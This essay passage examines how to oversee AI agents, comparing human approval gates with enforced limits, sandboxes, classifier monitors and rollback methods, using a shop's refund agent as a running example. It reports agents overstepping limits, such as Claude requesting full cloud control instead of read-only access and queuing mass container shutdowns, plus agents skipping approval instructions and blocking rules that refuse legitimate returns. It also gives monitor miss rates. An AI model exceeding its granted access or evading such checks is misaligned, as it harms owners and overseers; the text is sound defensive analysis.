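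Medical regulators classify software partly by how its output is used. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 with four categories, from I to IV (the strictest). Software can inform a clinician's decision, for example by listing treatment options. It can drive the decision by guiding the next diagnosis or treatment, or it can itself diagnose or treat. For a critical condition such as a stroke, these three uses fall into categories II, III and IV respectively. For a serious but less urgent condition they fall into I, II and III, and for a minor one into I, I and II. As in the car standard, the requirement depends on how serious the situation is as well as on how directly the software acts.

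Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. A doctor who sees only "prescribe 20 mg" and an approval button has little to review. An agent that sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy leaves the doctor no decision to make and falls well outside the exemption.

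### What a safety case has to show

A level sets how careful a company should be, but it doesn't establish whether a particular agent is safe enough. Engineers often use a safety case to answer that question. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case includes a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

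For the refund agent, the claim might be that it cannot lose more than 20,000 dollars before somebody inspects its work. The argument is that the payment software rejects any refund above 100 dollars and stops the agent after 200 refunds. The evidence includes tests in which engineers tried to break both limits. The assumptions are that the agent has no other way to pay customers, that nobody raises the limits during a sale, and that the person who restarts the agent looks at the refunds. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion fails even if every test was sound.

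International rules for self-driving cars are now built on this method. The United Nations adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must document a safety case, test the system virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal. They must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and run a safety management system that auditors inspect (UN News, 2026). While the drafts were under discussion, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote them said they relied more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. No list of tests could cover every road situation, or every request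 that customers send to an agent.

When a company removes the reviewer, it has to replace several assumptions in the safety case with evidence.

| With an effective reviewer, the case can assume that | Without one, it has to show that |
|---|---|
| Someone notices an unusual request before the action takes effect | The agent or other software recognises requests outside the operating conditions |
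| Someone checks that the action is aimed at the right account or system | The agent's permissions and automated checks keep it to the intended target |
| Work proceeds no faster than a person can check it | One misunderstanding cannot spread to thousands of actions |
| Someone can stop the work and knows how to continue | The agent can reach a safe stopping state, and staff can take over from there |
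| Rejected drafts show how often the agent is wrong | The company finds errors by sampling completed actions |
| Someone adapts when the shop's policy changes | The company updates and retests the agent before the new policy takes effect |

When companies estimate how reliably an agent would work without review, they can easily overlook the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose an assistive agent has made 10,000 code changes and 40 faulty ones reached customers, an apparent error rate of 0.4%. If the reviewer caught 80% of the faults, the agent actually made 200, and an unattended version would release all of them, for an error rate of 2%. The 0.4% rate reflects the work of the agent and reviewer together. To estimate how the agent would do alone, the company also has to count the rejected drafts, which it can do only if the reviewer recorded them.

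Evidence is also scarcest for the agents that need it most. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources on network and cloud operations and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without a person in the loop. Their review includes evidence from older network tools and other fields, which they keep separate from tests of language models. A program that reliably detects bad network settings can be a good gate, but its reliability doesn't prove that an agent has ever used it successfully.

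### When nobody can specify the agent's behaviour

Critics can object that these methods only work for systems whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics malfunction. When the refund agent confuses an item's price with the order total, the servers and payment software have worked as designed, so nothing has malfunctioned in that sense. Nobody can write down the right response to every possible customer message or list every way a language model might misread one. A slight change in a message's wording can also change what the model does. An integrity level could therefore make the agent's risk seem more precisely known than it is.

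The objection is strong against certifying the model itself but weaker against analyzing its actions, which engineers can often list without knowing what might cause them. Brewer and colleagues took each function of the car and asked what would happen if it were lost, excessive, insufficient, intermittent, reversed, unrequested or stuck. The shop could do the same with its refund tool. An excessive refund overpays the customer, a reversed one charges her, an unrequested one pays someone who returned nothing, and a stuck one repeats the payment. The shop can estimate the harm from each without knowing why the model would make the mistake.

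Companies can also set requirements when they have no credible error rate. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compared six standards and concluded that severity alone can serve as the measure of risk for software, as it does in the aviation standard DO-178C. The same applies wherever there is no statistically valid probability of failure. This approach is cautious, but it treats a model that fails once in a million actions like one that fails once in ten. A company can therefore relax the requirement only by reducing the worst harm the agent can do, not by using a more reliable model.

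That is possible even if the model stays unpredictable, because enforced limits can restrict the effects of its errors. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent parts of a system. One permitted division of a level D requirement assigns all of it to one part and leaves the other at ordinary quality management. For the refund agent, the payment limit would carry the whole requirement and the model none. Engineers can specify and test a 100-dollar limit completely, which they cannot do for a language model. The division is valid only if the parts are independent, so it would be invalid if the agent could edit the limit's settings.

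Limits on individual actions work best for agents with a few well-defined tools. An agent that can run any command on a server has too many possible actions to list, so its designers have to restrict the server and its permissions instead. Limits also control how much an agent does better than they control what its actions mean. A cap on the number of emails does not stop one of them from revealing a patient's diagnosis. An agent restricted to prescribing 30 common drugs could still kill a patient who is allergic to one of them. Software can check the allergy record, but the record may be out of date. If the remaining harm is severe, safety depends on the agent's judgement or on a person who approves the prescription.

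## The case for human approval of costly and irreversible actions

Supporters of human approval think a person should approve every costly and irreversible action before it takes effect, even if the agent is usually right. For example, a person who has to approve a prescription can ask the patient about allergies missing from the record.

### Why risk grows as people give up control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades AI systems by how much of a program the model controls. The table lists the paper's five levels, with an example of each from the online shop.

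| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarising a complaint |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sending a complaint to billing or to delivery |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Choosing the refund tool and filling in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Looking up the order, paying the refund and emailing the customer |
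| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writing its own program to change the shop's records |

A multi-step agent chooses among functions that people have written, whereas a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond any constraints people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and they prefer semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control.

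They collected definitions, product claims, case studies and news reports about agents. From these they identified 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how increasing the model's control would affect each one. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can finish more kinds of task. But errors also compound when an agent takes many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of error, about a third of runs will contain at least one.

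Developers also lose ways to prevent harm as agents become more autonomous. They can stop a multi-step agent from contacting outsiders by blocking that route in its code, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they did not foresee. People are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They acknowledge that others expect benefits, such as a counterweight to human error, but they think people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

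Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A reviewer who sees only an agent's account of what it is about to do is in a much weaker position, because they have no second source to check it against.

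Mitchell and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their levels also describe who controls the program rather than what is at stake. The refund agent chooses among fixed tools, so it counts as semi-autonomous even when it pays 4,000 refunds over a weekend with nobody watching. To keep control of such an agent, the shop has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval.

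### How an approval gate works

Suppose that the refund agent has again confused item prices with order totals. It has prepared a batch of 200 refunds worth 18,000 dollars, when the shop owes only 6,000. With an approval gate, the batch goes through five steps:

1. The payment software classifies the request by its cost and by how easily the shop could reverse it. The shop has decided in advance that any batch above 5,000 dollars needs approval.
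2. The software holds the payment. If nobody responds, the request fails. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this default for times when approvers are unreachable.
3. The software shows a reviewer the target and the effect: 200 customers, 18,000 dollars, an average refund of 90 dollars against the usual 30, and the time after which the shop can no longer recall the money. IMDA advises keeping such requests short and making the risk clear.
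4. The software records who decided, what they saw and what they chose. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer should also give a written justification.
5. If the reviewer approves, the software pays exactly the batch she saw. If she refuses, the agent abandons the batch or prepares a corrected one, which needs its own approval.

The figures in the third step should come from the payment system and past orders, because a summary written by the agent would describe the overpayment as the correct amount. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that the system that acts may also produce the explanation and confidence statement that justify the action. A plain-language explanation can still help a reviewer who cannot read the underlying command, but the reviewer then depends on the explanation being right. IMDA gives the example of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding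 agent, which explains a dense database command as a compressed backup that leaves the original unchanged.

The fifth step matters because circumstances can change between approval and action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about systems that check permissions only at startup. An attacker can exploit the old permission to run something that nobody would approve now.

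An approval gate also has to come before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described which tools the agents use, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints are. Companies may have gates that they do not describe in public, so these counts are weak evidence of how common gates are. But with so little public information, a customer or auditor often cannot tell whether a system's human oversight happens in time.

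### Who decides which actions need approval

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood an action will probably also misjudge its risk. The refund agent, for example, would not flag its 18,000-dollar batch as unusual. IMDA adds that software should enforce approval wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask.

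IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of live software.

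People set these tiers, but the agent still judges how urgent and complex each request is. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, and an employee could easily word one like the other. A gate on the tool that changes permissions would be safer, because it would apply regardless of how the agent classified the request.

Approving a whole class of actions in advance creates a similar problem. A CodeBuddy user may have given standing approval to a command that fetches documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

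### When harmless steps add up to harm

Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that operations that each seem safe can combine in harmful ways. The shop's agent might read a customer's note about her illness to answer a question about delivery, then email the courier. Both steps are routine, but if the agent pastes the note into the email, it reveals her illness to a stranger. A gate that rates each tool separately would let both steps through. It would also let the agent get around a 100-dollar limit by sending the same customer ten 90-dollar refunds.

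The shop can make its approval requirement depend on what has already happened. It could base the requirement on the total a customer has received that week, or require approval for outside emails once the agent has opened private records. For security, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. Developers could trace private data the same way.

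Another option is to have a person approve the whole plan, so that she sees the steps together. IMDA suggests letting her edit it too. But Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan. The software would therefore have to stop the agent whenever it departed from the plan.

A request can also combine a harmful step with a legitimate one. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, which destroys evidence. The agencies advise holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it. Such a rule covers a danger that someone has anticipated, but nobody can list every harmful sequence of actions in advance. This is one reason Mitchell and colleagues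 want people to supervise agents while they run as well as at fixed approval points.

### What governments ask for

Of these official texts, only the EU AI Act is binding law. The six cyber agencies offer recommended practices, and the Singapore government describes the IMDA framework as guidance in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The table lists each text's conditions for human approval.

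| Text | When a person has to approve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, at least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it | Binding, but not yet applicable |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | "high impact actions", and "actions where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, network egress (sending data out of a network) or deletion of critical records | Guidance |
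| IMDA | "High-stakes actions and decisions"; "Irreversible actions", such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments; "Outlier or atypical behaviour"; and limits that users set themselves | Guidance |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own over-reliance, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them. A system can meet these requirements without asking anyone to approve each action. Only the rule on biometric identification requires such approval, and it does not apply to some police and border uses.

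According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, however much money it lost, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose rather than by whether anyone can undo their actions.

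The cyber agencies come closer to a rule based on error cost and reversibility. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and recommend human approval particularly for actions that have high impact or are difficult to reverse. For high-stakes actions, they suggest that several agents agree before a person approves. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this last piece of advice strictly would have few costly actions to approve, and its approval steps would mainly catch agents that went beyond their tasks.

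The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, published further advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the centre wants an agent's instructions to state clearly when the agent should stop and seek human approval.

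IMDA's list is the most specific, but it would be hard to apply literally. It includes payments, so a person would have to approve each of the shop's 4,000 weekend refunds. At one minute each, that would take about 67 hours, which is more than the 48 hours in a weekend. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. Approving refunds in batches would reduce the work further. In batches of 200, the shop's weekend refunds would need only 20 approvals, which leaves time to review each batch properly.

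### Fatigue, deference and lost skill

Human approval is only as reliable as the reviewer. Reviewers who see hundreds of requests get tired and stop reading them. They also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and after years of approving work instead of doing it, they may forget how to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues accept all of this in their 2026 paper, and they think the problem gets worse with time. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when she must step in. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. Training could reinforce the decline if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, because tired reviewers would reward confident summaries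 that are easy to skim, and agents would produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not shown that it happens.

They would keep the reviewer and redesign her job. Better interfaces would help her regain a sense of what the agent is doing, for instance by grouping related changes and highlighting those that need judgement. Extra steps before approval would make her think, such as recording her own decision before she sees the agent's or stating an assumption her approval depends on. Employers would rotate staff between tasks, enforce breaks, split long shifts, and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI to maintain their skills. The reviewer should not benefit when the agent's work is approved, and employers should drop output targets that punish careful checking.

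Friction takes time, so it makes sense only where errors are expensive. In the refund example, an unchecked batch loses the shop about $1,002 on average, and a check costs $50. Friction that doubled the cost of the check would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate by five percentage points, for example from 14% to 19%.

Employers also need to know whether their reviewers are still paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything, though it may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If 2% of 500 batches are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will correctly reject eight, and one who catches 14% will reject one or two. That difference is too small to judge a reviewer by. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding known errors. If the shop planted 50 false batches, which the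 software would discard even if the reviewer approved them, the better reviewer would catch about 40 and the worse one about seven.

These remedies have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance. Mitchell and colleagues took most of their remedies from research on earlier kinds of automation and decision support, and they call for studies of how well the remedies work with agents.

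### The claim to a human decision-maker

There is also a moral argument for human approval that doesn't depend on how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent stops a disabled man's benefit, and such agents make fewer mistakes than officials do. He may still object that nobody considered his case. On this view, an organisation that makes a serious decision about someone owes them a decision by a person who weighed the reasons, could have decided otherwise and is accountable for the result. An agent can't be accountable in this way, even if it can produce reasons for its decision.

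If officials are wrong more often than the agent, meeting the demand for a human decision will mean that more people lose money they should have kept, and some of them would prefer the agent's more accurate decision. The demand is strongest when nobody can reverse the decision, because an appeal to a human would come too late. An office can restore a benefit and pay the arrears, so a prompt appeal may be enough if the recipient can manage without the money in the meantime.

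Nominal approval does not satisfy the demand for a human decision. An official who approves 300 terminations in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read the name and the amount. Her approval may even leave the affected person worse off, because the office can say that a human made the decision. To make the decision herself, she would need the evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse, and she should be able to explain her reasons to the person affected.

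X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, comes closer. Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and whom to select. They see the reasons for the agent's rankings, and their training covers cases it tends to misjudge, such as unusual careers. They might still anchor on its ranking, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, unless they form their own view first.

Affected people also need ways to complain, as Zhu and Cai call for, but Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly described how to contest an action. They suggest that affected people may need to know, at a minimum, what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected.

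## The case for enforced limits and recovery in place of routine approval

A shop that asks a clerk to approve every batch of refunds depends on the clerk's attention. Supporters of enforced limits would rather rely on restricting what the agent can do and on the shop's ability to undo it afterwards. People would still make a few decisions.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that users tune out repeated prompts on long tasks. Claude Code therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before the agent acts. Users seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions, although most single actions are probably harmless. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat human approval as one step that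 a policy can require. In their view, the policy has to specify when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer, and it should run outside the model.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated workspace on a computer. The operating system stops the agent's commands from reaching files or network addresses outside it, so the agent can destroy everything inside without harming a live system. In Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the sandbox separate from the permission checks that determine whether a command runs. If a harmful command passes those checks, the sandbox still limits what it can reach and therefore how much damage it can do. But sandboxes take work to maintain, and they don't suit every job. The refund agent can prepare its batches in one, but it needs access to the live payment system to issue refunds.

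A credential is a key that another system accepts as proof of permission. A narrow credential might allow only refunds on orders from the last 60 days. An expiring one might stop working after 15 minutes, limiting how long a runaway agent or a thief could use it. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch, but a credential that could only grant read-only roles would have prevented it without any check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Progent that narrows an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them, which saves human attention for changes that increase risk.

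Spending caps limit the total an agent can pay out, and rate caps limit how fast it can act. The payment software has to keep the count, because an agent can lose track and several agents may draw on the same budget. A rate cap helps only if somebody is watching. At 50 refunds an hour, the shop's agent could still make 2,400 wrong refunds over an unwatched 48-hour weekend and overpay by 144,000 dollars.

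Under default denial, software refuses every action that nobody has expressly allowed. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies this to agents that repair online services. The agents can express only seven types of repair, and a small program validates each proposal before it runs. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent can try up to three times. This design doesn't require anyone to trust the agent. It blocks dangerous actions that nobody anticipated, but also useful ones.

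A badly chosen rule for blocking actions can stop an agent from doing its job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored actions from 0 to 1 by how well later actions could reverse them, and blocked any that scored below 0.8. They tested the rule with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but five did worse in retail, where the rule mostly blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

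The airline gains are also hard to interpret. In a separate test of one model, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full scoring system, so the gains may have come from refusing more often. Kang and colleagues measured task success, not how much harm the rule prevented.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Permissions for single tools cannot stop two harmless steps from adding up to harm, as when the shop's agent reads a customer's note about her illness and then emails the courier. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take the earlier steps into account. Each policy j is a function

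π_j(A, P, s, Σ)

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Software outside the model then combines the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

One of their example policies applies whenever the agent sends something outside the company. Its score is the sensitivity of the most private data the agent has read, divided by the maximum rating. If the shop rates the note about illness 8 out of 10, an email to the courier scores 0.8. Another policy's score rises in proportion to the number of steps, so an agent that has taken 25 of a permitted 100 scores 0.25. Together they give v = 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. The software might then block the email, ask a person, or make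 the agent remove private details first. The shared record helps when one agent reads the note and passes its contents to another that writes to couriers.

The score is less precise than it looks, because a sensitivity rating divided by ten isn't a measured probability and the formula assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem, and they expect most practical policies to be simple yes-or-no rules.

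In this framework, ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path, and instructions in a prompt don't count as enforcement. Enforcement requires every action to pass through the policy software, which is harder to guarantee for agents that write and run their own code. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Nobody can write a rule for every command a coding agent might run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions start interactive sessions in it by default on every plan.

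Anthropic's documentation and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out the order of checks:

1. Rules written by the user or company come first. A deny rule blocks an action, and an ask rule brings up a prompt for a person. A narrow allow rule, such as permission to run the project's tests, lets an action through. Auto mode suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
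2. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, go ahead. So do ordinary edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The remaining actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first applies hard denials, which block an action whatever the user has asked for.
4. It then applies soft denials, which cover destructive actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk. An action that matches one can proceed only if it falls under a listed exception or the user has specifically asked for it. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

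The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, meaning sending private code, passwords or similar data to an outside destination. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it as trusted. Companies can add their own hard denials and deny rules that developers cannot override. If the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

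When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot persuade it to allow a bad action, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach it directly. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged.

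Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two together blocked only 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

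Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In one real case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units that run programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

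In Anthropic's own experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's default therefore supports replacing routine approval, but not approval of the actions where mistakes would do the most harm.

### Snapshots, transactions and compensating actions

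Some errors will pass every check, so the company also needs ways to recover. A snapshot records a system's state so that someone can restore it. In a staged release, the agent first applies a change to a small share of machines or customers, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Delayed commitment holds an action until the rest of the task has succeeded. A transaction groups several actions so that all take effect or none do. If a task fails after some of its actions have taken effect, compensating actions can offset them, usually in reverse order.

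GoEX, a 2024 proposal for software to run agents, argued for making their actions undoable. Researchers have since built and tested several such systems.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents that repairs cloud services without human help. Before a repair, the system records the current state. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system compares the severity of the problem before and after, measured as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If severity has risen, another agent undoes the commands in reverse order. The system refuses any action that cannot be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

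On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this gain to undo, which lets the agent try an ambitious repair and return to the starting point if it fails. They also prove that a finished repair never leaves the system worse than it was, if undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent changes the system at a time.

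The proof doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one example, a faulty update raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers would see that peak, though other agents never do. A leaked customer record also doesn't raise the score unless it sets off an alert.

Emails and payments need a different approach because restoring a snapshot does not undo them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse or delay them. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email until every booking succeeds. If one fails, it discards the email and cancels the other bookings.

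One test used 500 messages that should never have gone out because the task behind them had failed or changed. The table compares several ways of handling them.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Send at once, with no recovery | 500 |
| Send at once, then compensate | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and retry | 200 |
| Hold until the task succeeds | 0 |
| Hold, but with the message wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

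Every method also delivered all 500 valid messages. Delayed commitment clearly works better than compensation here, but only if somebody has classified the action correctly. In simulated retail tasks where 30% of tool calls were made to fail, Atomix finished 57% of tasks cleanly and the method that restores a saved state finished 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Holding actions back therefore helps mainly when they are irreversible.

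Atomix would not have stopped the shop's wrong refunds. It holds an action until the task succeeds, and this task would have registered as a success because every payment went through. Mohammadi and colleagues allow for a final check before commitment, but the shop would have to supply one, such as comparing each refund with the price of the returned item.

Multi-step work needs a list of which action reverses which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each action and pairs it with its opposite, such as booking and cancelling a flight. After a failure, the software retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC left no stray bookings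 in two of three runs, compared with one for an earlier system called SagaLLM and none for ordinary agents. With a stronger reasoning model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, but they show that even a short chain of cancellations can go wrong.

RAC has a risky default. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, although the tools whose actions are hardest to undo are the most likely to lack one. STRATUS refuses such actions, which is safer for an operational agent. Recovery software also needs its own limits. In a scheduling test without the usual limits, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up.

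Even a simple retry can do damage. If the shop's agent sends a refund and the connection drops after the bank pays it but before the confirmation arrives, trying again may pay the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in 12 kinds of office task, using 2,880 pairs of runs. In each pair, agents did the same task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost on tasks they could complete normally, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of cases. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of their runs.

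An idempotency key solves this problem for payments. It is a unique label attached to a request so that the server does not repeat a request it has already handled. With keys, correct recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. Keys made no difference when the server ignored them, so the shop should check that its payment provider supports them before letting an agent retry. The main experiment used two small models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models.

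Restoring an agent to an earlier point can make it repeat a payment, because it may no longer have a record of the first one. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, several studies from 2026 found that restored agents can repeat external actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can learn from it.

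Most of this evidence comes from tests, not working businesses. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found only one production study of agent-based applications, excluding agents that operate cloud systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well an agent recovers, and have no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent.

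### Four limits on the refund agent

The shop can combine these methods. In the earlier example, an unchecked batch of refunds cost it an average of p × (r·u + (1 − r)·D), where p is the chance that a batch is wrong, r is the share of wrong batches the shop can reverse, u is the cost of reversing one, and D is the loss from one it can't reverse.

Suppose that the shop adds four measures one after another:

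- **A cap per customer.** The payment software rejects any batch that would pay a customer more than 100 dollars in a week. If half of the wrong batches break this rule, p falls to 1%.
- **A daily total.** The software stops paying at 20,000 dollars a day. If the shop's only loss is the money it pays out, D falls to 20,000 dollars.
- **A holding period.** The money leaves on the next working day, after software has compared the batch with past ones and staff have looked into anything unusual. If this lets the shop cancel more of the wrong batches in time, r might rise to 90%.
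- **A repayment procedure.** Staff have a prepared message, warn customers before reclaiming money, and let them pay in instalments. This might reduce u to 50 dollars.

| Measures in place | p | r | u | D | Expected loss per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% | 200 | 100,000 | 1,002 |
| Customer cap | 1% | 50% | 200 | 100,000 | 501 |
| Plus daily total | 1% | 50% | 200 | 20,000 | 101 |
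| Plus holding period | 1% | 90% | 200 | 20,000 | about 22 |
| Plus repayment procedure | 1% | 90% | 50 | 20,000 | about 20 |

With all four measures in place, routine approval would no longer be worth its cost, because even a perfect reviewer who costs 50 dollars a batch would prevent only about 20 dollars of loss per batch. The worst case also improves. At one batch a day, the shop has about a 31% chance of losing 20,000 dollars at least once in a year, which it can survive. Without the measures, it would have about a 97% chance of losing 100,000 dollars at least once.

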